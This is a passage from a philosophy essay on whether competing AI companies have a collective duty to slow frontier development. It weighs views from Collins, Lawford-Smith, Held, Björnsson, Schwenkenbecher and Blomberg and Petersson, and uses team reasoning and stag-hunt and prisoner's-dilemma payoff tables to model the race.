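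Placani would reject de Haan's claim for a different reason. She thinks a group can have responsibility or duties as a group only if it is a moral agent. On her view, talk of the emitters' collective responsibility refers to the individual emitters, who should each leave the harming group. This view fits separate risks well, since each firm can answer for its own 2%. It fits racing less well, because we can't give an account of each firm's conduct without mentioning what the others were doing, though she could say that each firm is responsible for the pressure it puts on its rivals.

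If de Haan is right, the firms' collective responsibility for the race does not imply that they have a collective duty to stop racing. Someone who believes in that duty needs a separate argument that a group without a way of making decisions can have one. But even if the firms proved that they never had a collective duty, they might still be collectively responsible for the danger they created.

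## Whether a group that cannot decide can have a duty

De Haan's three firms have no shared way of making decisions, so under the Moral Agency Principle they have no duty as a group. Someone who doubts that principle can still be moved by an argument for the same conclusion, known as the agency objection, which starts from what duties are for:

1. The function of a duty is to guide decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can be guided in this way.
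3. A set of rival firms cannot make decisions.
4. So a set of rival firms has no duty.

The argument challenges the idea that the firms have a duty together, beyond the duties each has alone. Each firm can decide, so its own duties are unaffected. If the argument works, mutual dependence is not enough for a collective duty, since the gang members on Cripps's island depend on one another completely and still cannot decide anything as a group.

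Holly Lawford-Smith reaches the same conclusion from the principle that "ought" implies "can". She imagines three friends who find a broken-down car that would take all three of them to push. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. It would be pointless for the third to push alone, so at most she ought to push if the others do. Lawford-Smith denies that the three together ought to push the car, because each friend controls only her own pushing and nothing controls what the three do together.

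She accepts that talk of a group's duty is sometimes harmless shorthand for the duties of its members. Suppose a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains. Then "the customers ought not to complain" means that each of them ought not to. The shorthand also works when every contribution does some good whatever others do, as with donations for mosquito nets. An AI firm that makes its own models safer is like a donor, but a long slowdown is like the case of the car.

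She accepts that, on her view, if twenty people watch a man being beaten to death and several of them together could have saved him, we may lament his death but can't call it avoidable, because no agent had control over it. It would also follow, implausibly, that a disaster caused by four AI companies racing each other was unavoidable, even if all four saw it coming and each was able to hold back.

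### Which groups can decide

Whether the firms can decide together depends on how much organisation a decision requires. In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins sorts all groups of agents into three kinds and argues that only one kind, collectives, can have duties.

| Kind of group | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Its members are united under a group decision-making procedure that works rationally and can take account of moral considerations | The UK; three friends on a day at the beach |
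| Coalition | Its members openly have the same goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it, but they have no such procedure | Environmentalists; the oil lobby |
| Combination | Any other set of agents | Humanity; the people in a pub |

The members can themselves be groups. Collins treats the international community, for example, as a combination of states.

The members of a coalition need a goal that doesn't mention any of them in particular. If Stephanie and Holly each want to win their tennis match, they have different goals, because one wants Stephanie to win and the other wants Holly to. Collins denies that bankers are a coalition if each only wants to save their own bank, and AI firms that each want to be first are in the same position. The firms could all want frontier development to slow down, though, and in September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest labs all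 said publicly that they did. It is less clear that they are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing that goal, since Anthropic did not do the same when OpenAI paused some of its training in August. So the firms are somewhere between a combination and a coalition, and on Collins's view they have no collective duty either way.

It would not take much to make the AI firms a collective. The friends at the beach have a decision-making procedure because they talk about where to have lunch until they all agree, and each is prepared to go along with the result. If each tries to please the others and guesses wrongly, the group may even choose pizza that nobody wants. Collins writes in her *Precis of Group Duties* that a collective can last only a few minutes and often has no formal voting. She also allows that price-fixing corporations can form one. By this standard, the firms would become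 a collective if their chief executives held a conference call to settle how fast to go and each was committed to accepting the outcome.

The third premise of the agency objection may therefore be true only because the firms haven't made that call. This creates an odd incentive, since a firm could avoid a collective duty by refusing to talk. Collins can answer that each firm would still have its own duty to respond to the others, which may include helping to set up a collective. But then the firms would have a duty as a group only after doing much of what we wanted to criticise them for not doing.

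Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that the three categories are too rigid for real groups, and that we should look first at what the people involved know. She describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane had a bad fall, and she and the other rider, Alice, stopped to help. It is hard to say whether she and Alice were a coalition or a collective when they stopped, and the answer seems to make little difference to what they owed Jane. Collins accepts that there are borderline cases and that many groups develop gradually from one kind into another. These cases are a problem for her because, on her account, a group acquires a duty when it crosses the line.

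### Abilities without obligations

In a later paper, *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins argues that large groups that are not agents can have abilities but not obligations. She therefore agrees with Lawford-Smith that humanity has no duty to halt climate change, but thinks humanity is probably able to halt it.

Her argument for abilities begins with simple cases. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, the two of them are able to play a duet, even if they have never met. (The example is Barbara Vetter's.) A mob was able to storm the US Capitol, although no rioter could have done so alone or made the others act at the right moment. Collins gives three reasons for crediting the group itself with the ability:

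- The result depends on how the members' acts fit together, and a list of what each could do in isolation leaves that out.
- Different members could produce the same result in different ways. If one person stopped flying and another began cutting down trees, humanity would still be able to make the planet uninhabitable.
- The group's ability gives a more unified explanation of what happened. The standard price of milk is easier to explain by what buyers and sellers are able to do together than by a separate story about each of them.

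Collins argues that we care whether an outcome came about through somebody's agency, which answers the objection that a volcano is able to erupt in this sense. If we find a path through a forest, we want to know whether the plants just happened to grow that way or whether thousands of walkers wore it down over the years. The walkers as a group are not an agent, but each walker is, whereas no part of a volcano is an agent.

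On Collins's definition, a group is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of actions that would robustly secure it. "Robustly" rules out flukes. Fifty random philosophers at a conference are not able to hit the bull's eye with every dart tonight, since at least one would almost certainly miss. But the outcome doesn't have to be likely. Humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. It won't happen, but it would if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Collins thinks this matters politically, because it stops us from claiming we can't do something when we just don't want to.

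The leading AI firms are probably able, in this sense, to slow the frontier for a while. Each can hold back, and if they all did, the frontier would slow, whether they trained smaller models or spent longer on testing. If the slowdown lasted longer than their lead over Chinese developers, the pattern would no longer be robust unless those developers joined in. Within that limit, firms that describe themselves as trapped in a race may in fact each be unwilling to stop unless the others do. On Collins's account, unlike Lawford-Smith's, we can also say that a disaster was avoidable.

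She denies that such groups have obligations because she thinks they can't make decisions. She considers three ways in which they might seem to.

Suppose every human being decides to halt climate change. Collins thinks there are then billions of decisions with the same content, each controlled by the person who made it. Saying that humanity decided explains nothing further. A majority would not be enough for a group decision either, unless the group already had a rule that the majority decides. The leaders who endorsed a slower pace on 12 September likewise made separate decisions with the same content, since each spoke for one firm.

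Members of an internet forum might argue until they all agree on what to do. If the forum has no commitment to reaching a consistent position as a group, Collins thinks each member has still decided separately. Even someone who promises to do whatever the rest do is following many individual decisions.

*They make conditional commitments.* Suppose I say that I'll go for a walk if you will, and you reply "Then I will". David Velleman argued that we thereby settle together what both of us will do. Collins replies that both statements help to cause each walk, but that not every cause of an action is a decision to do it. If I decide to turn left provided that the driver ahead does, he has not taken part in my decision. Velleman's walkers come closer to deciding together, because they speak openly and respond to each other, but Collins sees only two deciders communicating.

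Conditional commitments are the hardest of the three for her to dismiss. If one AI firm offers to pause for three months provided its rivals do too, and they all accept, this looks a lot like the friends agreeing on lunch. The best distinction is that the friends have committed to acting on whatever they conclude together, whereas the firms have committed only to one pause. If that is the difference, it is small, and it would disappear if the firms also agreed to keep meeting and to abide by what they concluded.

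Collins also has to show that having a duty requires the ability to decide. In *Group Duties* she argued that doing one's duty earns moral credit, and that nobody earns moral credit without making a decision. Björnsson objected with the case of a woman who sees a wallet on the seat beside her and never considers taking it. She seems to deserve some credit for leaving it alone, though she decided nothing. The later paper drops the appeal to moral credit and argues instead from how we treat those who have duties. We make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. An adult with a good excuse for breaking a promise may still owe an apology, whereas a baby who keeps its parents awake owes them nothing, which suggests that it never had a duty to be quiet, rather than that it had one and was excused. And when we demand or advise something, we leave the decision to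 whoever we are addressing, so they must be able to make one.

### Half a dozen firms that can telephone one another

Collins restricts her conclusion to large groups, such as humanity and carbon emitters, and leaves open whether it applies to smaller ones. But much of her reasoning doesn't depend on size. If two walkers who exchange conditional promises have not made a group decision, neither have four companies that do the same. As long as the firms lack a procedure for making decisions as a group, her argument counts against the claim that they form a single entity with its own duty.

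The size of the group matters for a different claim, that its members have one duty jointly. Felix Pinkert and Schwenkenbecher defend duties of this kind. The firms would hold the duty, and each firm can make decisions, so a defender of joint duties can accept that the set of firms makes none. A collective duty requires no more than a joint duty of this kind, since several agents can have a duty together without any further agent having it.

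Collins objects that joint duties can't guide anybody in large groups. She imagines God or aliens broadcasting "halt climate change" through a giant loudspeaker. Anyone who hears this will feel that the demand greatly overestimates what they can do. She accepts that a joint duty may be more plausible with only two people, because the demand is not so far beyond what each can decide.

Suppose the loudspeaker instead tells the leading AI firms to slow the frontier down. No firm can do that alone, so each would have to work out what the demand means for its own conduct, which isn't difficult. OpenAI, for example, knows which other companies matter, its own conduct makes a large difference, and its obvious next step is to call the others. If the firms are willing, they can work out who should do what. Their situation is much closer to that of two people at a roadside than to that of eight billion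 people facing climate change.

The comparison becomes weaker as the task grows. A slowdown of several years would need many more companies, some of which would have strong reasons to refuse. A single firm would then have much less idea what a demand to slow the frontier required of it. So Collins's argument allows for the leading firms to have a joint duty to bring about a short slowdown, but counts more strongly against a joint duty to bring about a long one.

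Lawford-Smith would say that even the smaller duty is unnecessary. If the loudspeaker's message leads each firm to call the others, we could have told each firm to do that in the first place. A defender of the duty must reply that when the slowdown doesn't happen, something goes wrong beyond each firm's failure to call the others.

### Blame for failing to organise

In Held's best-known case, the passengers in an underground carriage watch one person attack another. Several of them together could stop it, but nobody acts. Held thought the passengers are responsible, as a random collection of people, for failing to act as a group. Her verdict is weaker when people can't agree on what to do, as with her three pedestrians at the collapsed building. They may all be responsible for failing to organise themselves, even if none of them is responsible for failing to do what an organised group should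 have done.

If Held is right, we can blame people for lacking a decision procedure, so that lack can't also excuse them. But her examples may not show this. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports an objection by Stanley Bates, who noticed that Held's groups all have at least an informal decision procedure and discuss what they might do. If so, these groups can already decide, and her examples are not evidence about groups that can't.

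Bates's objection does little to help the AI firms. If people in an emergency have an informal procedure because they discuss their options, companies that discuss a slowdown are close to having one too, and the third premise of the agency objection becomes doubtful. If such discussion isn't enough for a procedure, Bates's objection doesn't undermine Held's examples.

Petersson does not require a procedure. He thinks that what matters in Held's cases is that the people involved consider what they could do as a group, and then choose badly. He varies a case in which someone is trapped under a girder that two people could lift:

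- If the two potential rescuers can't communicate at all, nobody is to blame.
- If one or both refuse even to think about what they could do together, each who refuses is individually to blame.
- If they agree to heave at the same moment, but argue about whether to do it on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, it is reasonable to blame them as a group.

The leading AI firms can communicate, though competition law may restrict what they say. A firm that has never considered a joint slowdown is like the rescuer who refuses to think about lifting together, and it is individually responsible for that failure. But by the autumn of 2026 the leaders of all four firms had publicly considered slowing down together. If they argue about the terms until it is too late, they will resemble the pair who couldn't agree when to lift. Petersson is concerned with blame for harm, and de Haan denies that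 a group must breach a collective duty to be collectively to blame. Still, it is hard to see what we would be blaming the pair for if they had no duty to lift the girder.

Held also thought that if a random collection is responsible for failing to act, every member shares that responsibility, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, changes the underground case to show why this is wrong. You are in the carriage and can't safely tackle the attacker alone. You call the police and ask the other passengers for help, but they avoid your eye. Schmid thinks you are not to blame at all. Yet it would be odd to say that only the others failed to act as a group, since they should have acted with you. So the group that failed includes you, even though you did nothing wrong.

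This example is the best answer to the objection that a joint duty is superfluous. If each passenger's only duty were to look for partners, you would have done yours and the others would have neglected theirs. That account leaves out the most important failure, which is that nobody stopped the attack. Similarly, an AI firm might call all its rivals, offer reasonable terms and get no reply. It would have done what it could, and the others would be at fault for ignoring it. But the firms together ought to have slowed the frontier, and one firm's unanswered calls do not fulfil that duty.

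Schmid explains whose failure it was by appealing to self-knowledge. The physicist Ernst Mach once got on a bus, saw a shabby man and didn't realise he was looking at himself in a mirror. Schmid adds a moral version, in which Mach sees the man in the mirror rudely blocking an elderly passenger's way. Mach knows the man is doing wrong, but he isn't responsible in the usual way until he realises "that's me". Schmid thinks people can also have this kind of knowledge together, about what *we* should be doing. Strangers can have it without any organisation, provided they are jointly aware of the situation and share a moral outlook.

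The firms are jointly aware of the danger, since each follows what the others say and release. But they only partly share a moral outlook, and a firm that sincerely thought the danger exaggerated would not know that "we" should slow down. Schmid's account would then exclude that firm from the group because of what it believes, much as an intentionalist account excludes Cripps's teenage rebel. The account also can't show that a collective duty exists. People can know that they should do something together only if it is true that they should, and the agency objection is that it isn't true. Schmid can still explain why a failure belongs to us once we grant that we had a duty.

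Schmid also discusses a case by Sara Rachel Chant that resembles an arms race. Three people hold one another at gunpoint, so anyone who lowers a gun may be shot. A child nearby is dying of thirst, and they could save the child with the last of their water. Chant concludes that none of them is individually responsible for the child's death, but that the three are responsible together. Schmid agrees that they failed together, but objects that Chant does not explain what makes the failure a shared one. In one respect, the comparison gives the AI firms more of an excuse than they have, because a firm can stop racing for a few weeks and survive, as OpenAI has shown.

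### One duty with several bearers

Bill Wringe replies to the agency objection by distinguishing who has a duty from who it is addressed to. He argues that a group's duty can still guide decisions because it is addressed to the group's members, who can make them. He thinks the whole world has an obligation to make sure that the poor can subsist, for example. That obligation is addressed to individuals, who may have to help set up institutions to meet it.

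This is a good reply to the first two premises as they stand, since they require only that a duty guide somebody. But it makes duties too easy to create. Suppose a baby needs a vaccination before its first birthday, and we tell the parents, who can decide to arrange it. The duty belongs to the parents, and it would be silly to say that the baby has it and we have merely addressed it to them. Wringe can answer that a group's members, unlike a baby's parents, are parts of it, and that what they do makes up what the group does. That difference is relevant, but it brings his view close to a joint duty. If we address the firms, and they make the decisions and their acts make up the slowdown, there is little reason to insist that the duty belongs to the set of firms instead of to the firms jointly.

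Wringe's reply is also open to Collins's point about guidance, because a demand has to be of some use to those it addresses. One person can do very little in response to a demand to end world poverty. The reply works better for a handful of companies than for the global population Wringe had in mind.

Björnsson gives a fuller account of where such a duty comes from, starting with what we can properly expect each person to care about. On his view, several people together have an obligation to bring about an outcome when their caring as much as they should would bring it about in the normal way, and no one person's concern would be enough. Collins notes that the individuals themselves can have the sensitivity to moral reasons that this requires, so nothing over and above them has to be motivated. In the case of the broken-down car, the three friends would get up and push if they all cared enough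 about the stranded driver. They have the obligation even though two of them are sulking, because we can expect them to care more than they do.

His account fits the firms well. We can expect any company to care about not killing large numbers of people. If each of the leading firms cared about this as much as it should, they would presumably contact one another, try to agree on terms and slow down if they judged it necessary. They don't need an existing decision procedure or a sense of themselves as a group to do this. A firm can't escape the obligation by caring less, since the test is what it ought to care about. On his account, the duty is collective because one firm's proper concern would not be enough to slow frontier development.

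The main difficulty is that good will may not be enough. The firms could all care as much as anyone could ask and still fail, because they misjudged one another or because competition lawyers stopped them from talking. Björnsson, quoted in Knudsen's *Groups and Second-Person Competence* (2025), has a sensible answer for blame. People share blame for an event when it can be straightforwardly explained by their "lack of proper concern". If the firms raced only because a regulator forbade them to cooperate, a lack of concern would not explain the race, and they would not be to blame for it. But only firms that have really tried can use this excuse, and a firm that cared enough would press the regulator for permission to cooperate.

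Lawford-Smith could still say that each firm has only a duty to care. But we expect the firms to care for the sake of other people, whose safety depends on what the firms do together. Of the replies to the agency objection, Björnsson's seems the most successful for a small number of firms, because it shows how a joint duty could guide each of them without assuming that they already form an organised group.

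### Whether companies can sympathise together

Knudsen makes a further demand of groups that lack a decision procedure. If you are standing on my foot and I tell you to move, you have a reason to move that comes from my claim on you, not merely from a general wish to reduce suffering. Knudsen thinks a group can be accountable for ignoring such claims only if it can sympathise with others, act on that sympathy, and reproach itself when it fails. Sympathising with someone means roughly understanding what their situation is like for them and being emotionally disposed to promote their well-being.

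A loose group can meet these conditions through its members. In Knudsen's example, people in an adventure race see a child fall into a lake. None is big enough to rescue the child alone. They exchange horrified glances, then pull the child out together. They sympathise jointly if each responds partly because of the others and adjusts to them. If one laughs, thinking the fall is part of a game, that person will reconsider on seeing the fear on the others' faces. If the rescue fails, they can feel guilty on behalf of the group, which a spectator could not.

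When the members are companies, each company must be able to sympathise and reproach itself, and the companies must also be able to do so jointly. Philosophers disagree about the first requirement. Knudsen points to Björnsson and Kendy Hess, who argue that an organisation's commitments to values and beliefs can be similar enough to guilt or resentment, and to Collins and Frank Hindriks, who think that an organisation can sometimes have such attitudes through its members' feelings. On either view, an AI firm could probably qualify. It employs people who are frightened of what its models might do to the public, and it can let that fear affect its decisions. It can also investigate its own failures and treat them as wrongs rather than as bad publicity.

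The second step is harder because joint sympathy can fail when people doubt one another. In a footnote, Knudsen imagines that the racers had bullied one another earlier in the day, and that each had come to doubt that the others were capable of sympathy. Knudsen thinks they would not then sympathise jointly with the child, even if every one of them was horrified. AI firms have many reasons for similar doubts. When the leading company calls for a slowdown, it can look like an attempt to keep its lead, and a pause can look like an attempt to please regulators. Knudsen addresses such motives in another version of the lake case, in which the racers act for the wrong reason because they save the child to impress a judge who is awarding a prize for morality.

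The best evidence of joint concern comes from the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They worked for rival firms, each could see that the others had signed, and they were worried about the same people. As a loose group of individuals, they come close to meeting Knudsen's conditions for sympathy. But most of them can't commit their employers to anything, and the executives who can have the most reason to distrust one another.

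So the firms may not yet be able to sympathise jointly, and if Knudsen is right, the public can't hold them accountable as a group for ignoring its claim to be kept safe. That would be awkward, because companies could then reduce this accountability by giving one another grounds for distrust. But the problem would be limited to this kind of accountability, since Knudsen doesn't claim that every moral duty depends on sympathy. Björnsson's account requires only that each firm ought to care, whatever it believes about the others. On that account, distrust gives a firm a reason to seek terms it can check, but doesn't release any of the firms from the duty.

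## Reasoning as "we" without a shared intention

Björnsson derives the firms' joint duty from what each of them ought to care about. But two people can care as much as they should and still not know what to do when the right act for each depends on what the other does. Blomberg and Petersson argue in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* (2023) that people can have a duty together only if each of them is also able to ask "What ought we to do?", though nobody needs to have actually asked it. Their position lies between Gilbert's, which requires a joint commitment, and Cripps's, which requires only that people depend on one another.

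### Two rescuers who cannot talk

A fire has trapped three children in a building, one in room one and two in room two. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, arrive from opposite sides and cannot communicate. Each has time to reach only one room. Agnetha has to break in and Benny has to bring his fire extinguisher, so a rescue works only if they go to the same room. Neither runs a serious risk, and all this is common knowledge between them. The numbers below stand for moral value, here the number of children saved, and both neighbours want to maximise it.

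| | Benny goes to room two | Benny goes to room one |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to room two | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agnetha goes to room one | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that they ought to save the two children, but Blomberg and Petersson argue that neither could work this out by asking only "What ought I to do?". Agnetha should go to whichever room Benny chooses. If q is the probability that he chooses room two, going there has an expected value of 2q and going to room one has an expected value of 1 − q, so room two is better whenever q is above one third. But she cannot estimate q independently, because Benny's choice depends on his estimate of what she will do. Caring more about the children would not help, since both neighbours already want to save as many as they can.

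Blomberg and Petersson argue that Agnetha can't consistently treat Benny's two options as equally likely. If she did, room two would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and room one 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she would go to room two. But a rational Benny would make the same calculation, and Agnetha knows this. She should therefore be more than 50% confident that he will go to room two, which contradicts her starting estimate.

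Another reply is that room two stands out as the best place to go. Blomberg and Petersson say that room one also stands out, as the worse of the two places where a rescue could succeed. This is a little strained, since no rescuer would choose a room for being worse. But they are right that a tendency to pick whatever stands out does not explain why picking it is rational.

The puzzle disappears if Agnetha starts with what the pair could do. The best they could do together is save two children, and her part in that is to go to room two, so she goes. Seeing the choice as one that "we" face is called we-framing, and working out the best combination of acts and then doing one's part in it is called team reasoning. Blomberg and Petersson take their model of team reasoning from the economist Michael Bacharach, who thought that people don't choose to start thinking this way. He suggested that a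 situation can prompt it by making plain how much people's interests depend on one another, although Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested this.

### An ability that nobody has to use

On Blomberg and Petersson's account, several moral agents have a collective duty to do something if and only if:

1. Doing it brings about the morally best outcome available.
2. They are able to do it together in the circumstances.
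3. Each is able, in the circumstances, to take up the group's point of view, to reason about what "we" ought to do, and to recognise the act as something they could do together.

They relax the third condition for emergencies. If a large person starts to fall between two people walking side by side, the two may have a duty to catch him even if they have no time to reason as a team. But the two must have the general ability to reason this way, since otherwise they could not learn from blame afterwards.

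Blomberg and Petersson use a comparison with memory to explain why an unused ability is enough for a duty. Someone who has promised to do something next week has a duty to do it even if she forgets, because the duty requires only that she is able to remember. Similarly, Agnetha and Benny ought to save the two children even if neither of them ever thinks about what the pair could do.

*Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher, 2019) describes two hikers who find a third trapped under a fallen tree that neither can lift alone. If each thinks "I ought to lift if the other does", they may wait for each other indefinitely. They may also both walk away without breaking any duty, because the condition was never met. Schwenkenbecher thinks the hikers have a collective duty precisely when each *ought* to reason as part of a "we", given the evidence available. If one of them has no evidence that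 lifting the tree together is the best option, there may be no collective duty yet, but the other can create one by calling her over. *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) revises the condition: conscientious deliberation must lead all of them, or enough of them, to believe that the joint option is best.

Blomberg and Petersson object that people can have a collective duty even when it would be pointless for any of them to team reason. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to go to room two, whatever they conclude. Neither has a duty to team reason, since it would achieve nothing. Or suppose they are racists, and each knows that the other will refuse to help the two children in room two because of their skin colour. On Schwenkenbecher's account, Agnetha and Benny then seem to have no collective duty. Blomberg and Petersson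 think that they do have one, and that they share the blame if the children die. This is hard to deny, because it would be perverse if a vice freed people from a duty once it became common knowledge.

The disagreement matters for AI firms because each has good evidence that the others will race. If that evidence could remove their collective duty, firms with worse reputations would owe the public less. Schwenkenbecher can soften this result by allowing that someone may have a *pro tanto* obligation to join in, one that other considerations can outweigh, even when they know that too few others will. But she also thinks that others' willingness to act helps determine whether this becomes an all-out obligation, so a collective duty that depends on these obligations would still be weakest where the rivals are most reckless.

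A firm might instead say that it is *unable* to help slow the frontier because its rivals refuse. Collins has defended a similar thought. Someone with a fear of heights may be unable to go up the Eiffel Tower because she can't bring herself to try, and Benny likewise can't rationally try to save the two children if he knows that Agnetha won't help. Blomberg and Petersson reply that a phobia removes an ability, whereas Agnetha's refusal only removes Benny's opportunity to use his. We can't treat her willingness as fixed when we ask what the two of them ought to do, because the answer should also settle whether she ought to be willing. Benny may have a duty to try to persuade her if there is a reasonable chance of success, but Blomberg and Petersson don't conclude that he should run to room two alone.

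### Coalition-reasoning

Collins agrees that both neighbours should go to room two, but she thinks they can reach that conclusion by reasoning as individuals, in a way she calls coalition-reasoning. Each knows that they both want to save as many children as possible and believe going to room two is the best way to do it. This gives each some evidence that the other will go there. Each also knows that the other has this evidence, which makes the other still more likely to go, and Collins describes their confidence as "ratcheting up" until each can presume that the other will be there. It is then best for each to go to room two. Collins can explain this without saying that the pair has a duty, since each neighbour has only an individual duty to reason this way and act on the result.

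It is hard to explain where the first piece of evidence comes from. Benny's wish to save as many children as possible gives him a reason to go to room two only if he expects to find Agnetha there. If the ratcheting starts from an even chance, it runs into the same contradiction as before. If it is only a psychological process, it may explain what people do without showing that it is rational. Collins answers that team reasoning also relies on a psychological mechanism, because people don't choose to see themselves as a group. Blomberg and Petersson reply that going to room two is plainly rational from the pair's point of view once Agnetha adopts it, whereas they doubt that coalition-reasoning makes going there rational from any point of view.

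Their argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it concerns rationality, and establishing a duty takes a further step. Collins objects that she could deliberate from her dog's point of view about what it ought to do, and the dog would still have no duties. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dog can't take part in the deliberation, whereas Agnetha and Benny can each ask what the two of them ought to do.

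### A race in which slowing down together pays

Competing firms can lose something by cooperating, unlike Agnetha and Benny, so they need a different table. In this invented case, a firm that races gets 2 whatever the others do. If all the firms slow down, each gets 3. A firm that slows down while any other races gets 0. With two firms, the payoffs are:

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
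| Firm A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. If both firms race, neither gains by changing course alone, and the same is true if both slow down. Blomberg and Petersson use these payoffs to show another problem with treating a partner's options as equally likely. A firm that did so would value slowing down at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and racing at 2, so both firms would race and do worse than if both had slowed down.

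A firm may have better evidence about its rivals than that. Suppose there are n firms, and one thinks each rival will slow down with probability p, independently of the rest. The rivals all slow down with probability p^(n−1), so the firm can expect 3p^(n−1) from slowing down, against a certain 2 from racing. Slowing down is worthwhile only if 3p^(n−1) > 2, or equivalently p > (2/3)^(1/(n−1)).

| Number of firms | Lowest p at which slowing down breaks even | Expected payoff from slowing down if p is 0.9 |
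|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1.77 |

So a firm that is 90% confident in each rival should slow down if there are four firms, but race if there are six. Six firms with this much confidence in one another will all race, and each will get 2 when it could have had 3.

Assuming that the rivals act independently is pessimistic, because a frightening accident or a new law could make them all slow down at once. If they were certain to act alike, a firm would only need to believe that the chance of their slowing down was above 0.67, regardless of how many rivals there were. But each rival's choice depends partly on what it expects this firm to do, so the firm can't treat p as fixed.

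Team reasoning avoids the regress. The firms do best if they all slow down, so each firm's part is to slow down. But the payoffs here measure what is good for the firms, whereas the payoffs in the burning building case measured moral value. Firms that asked only what would be best for "us" might decide to fix prices. Blomberg and Petersson point out that people who take up a group's point of view need not pursue the group's interests, and can ask what the group morally ought to do. To answer that, the firms would have to take into account everyone a disaster might harm. If slowing down makes a disaster less likely, the case for it is stronger than the payoffs in the table show.

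Blomberg and Petersson hold that the firms can have a duty together although no single firm has a duty to do its part, so their view doesn't imply that a firm should slow down when it knows a rival will race. More surprisingly, they also accept that individuals may be permitted to act in ways that keep them from doing what they ought to do together. In their second fire example, Agnetha and Benny could each save one child alone, or they could save three others together. If morality lets each of them give special weight to saving a child personally, each may choose the certain rescue of one child, even though together they ought to save the three. Blomberg and Petersson think there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide whether the individual or the group point of view should prevail.

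If they are right, a firm could race permissibly from its own point of view while the firms together did wrong, so a collective duty would not necessarily override a firm's reasons for racing. Schwenkenbecher's view is more useful here, because she holds that the value of the joint option can give a firm a reason to think as part of the group.

### When trust is not enough

Now suppose a firm gets 4 if it races while all the others slow down, perhaps because it wins most of their customers. The other payoffs stay the same.

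| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other firm does. Complete trust no longer helps, because a firm that is certain its rival will slow down gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down too. Having more firms doesn't change this. On average, racing is worth 2 + 2p^(n−1) and slowing down is worth 3p^(n−1), which is always less because p^(n−1) cannot be greater than 1.

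Something must therefore make it less attractive to race alone. A penalty of 2 would bring back the earlier game, in which enough trust makes slowing down worthwhile. Without the penalty, firms that reason as a team would still conclude that they should slow down, since they do best together if they all get 3. The firms also still have a collective duty on Blomberg and Petersson's account, because a tempted firm can still see what the firms ought to do. But a firm that goes back to thinking only about itself has a reason to race, even if it trusts all the others.

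Writers on AI disagree about which game is closer to reality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing, but rejects it, arguing that racing is too dangerous to be in anyone's interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise models a race between states to build superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", which is structured like a stag hunt. Both conclusions depend on how dangerous AI is, so a firm that thinks the danger is small could still consider itself to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

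Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a leading firm would lose by slowing down against a rival that always races. In one example, the leader slows until the rival catches up, then races again. Its expected profit is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is about 1.5%, far less than in the invented case, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

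Firms also deal with one another repeatedly, which reduces the temptation to race. Askell and colleagues note that the prospect of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sometimes sustain a slow pace by each threatening to race permanently if the other speeds up. Hidden progress weakens this threat, so the payoff of 4 depends partly on how long a firm could race in secret. The firms could reduce that payoff by letting others see what they are doing.

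### Whether a company can ask the question

Blomberg and Petersson write about human beings, who can switch between points of view much as they can see a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. A company doesn't experience such a switch, but if it is a group agent, it can still reason about what the firms ought to do. Its decision-makers can consider options that several firms could carry out only together, and the company can then act on their conclusion. In one respect this is easier for a company than for a person, because a board can put the question on its agenda, whereas a person may have to wait for the situation to prompt it.

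A company's duties to its shareholders give it a reason against some joint options, but it can still consider them. Blomberg and Petersson discuss a similar conflict, taken from the philosopher Alexander Dietz. You and I are about to rescue two strangers when I learn that my own child is in danger, and I can't help with both rescues. I may be torn between what we ought to do and what I ought to do, but only because I can consider both. The conflict is milder for the company, since shareholders mostly stand to lose money, and a catastrophe would be bad for them too. If the law really forbade a company to slow down, the company might lack the ability to do its part, which is a different condition in Blomberg and Petersson's account.

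Askell and colleagues add that people who care about the effects of AI run these companies, invest in them and work for them. They warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling. Still, a company isn't automatically able to think in every way its employees can. Suppose the safety staff ask what all the firms should do, while the executives ask only how to stay ahead. The company has the capacity to think as part of the industry if the staff's question can reach the people who decide and affect what they do. It probably lacks that capacity if those people always reject, without considering it, any option that requires a rival's cooperation. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the capacity is missing, because a company whose directors argue about whether to think as one firm or as part of an industry can clearly do both.

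Executives' public statements about what "we" should do are some evidence that their firms can reason as "we", but such statements are easy to make. Internal records would be better evidence, especially plans in which a firm gives itself a part alongside its rivals and considers whether the terms would be fair to all of them. A decision that makes sense as part of a joint effort, but not as the firm's best response to what it expected its rivals to do, would also be better evidence. In 2018, OpenAI said that it would stop competing with a careful project that came close to building highly capable AI first, and would help it instead. A company needs some ability to look beyond its own position to adopt such a policy, but adopting it doesn't show that the company would follow it under pressure.

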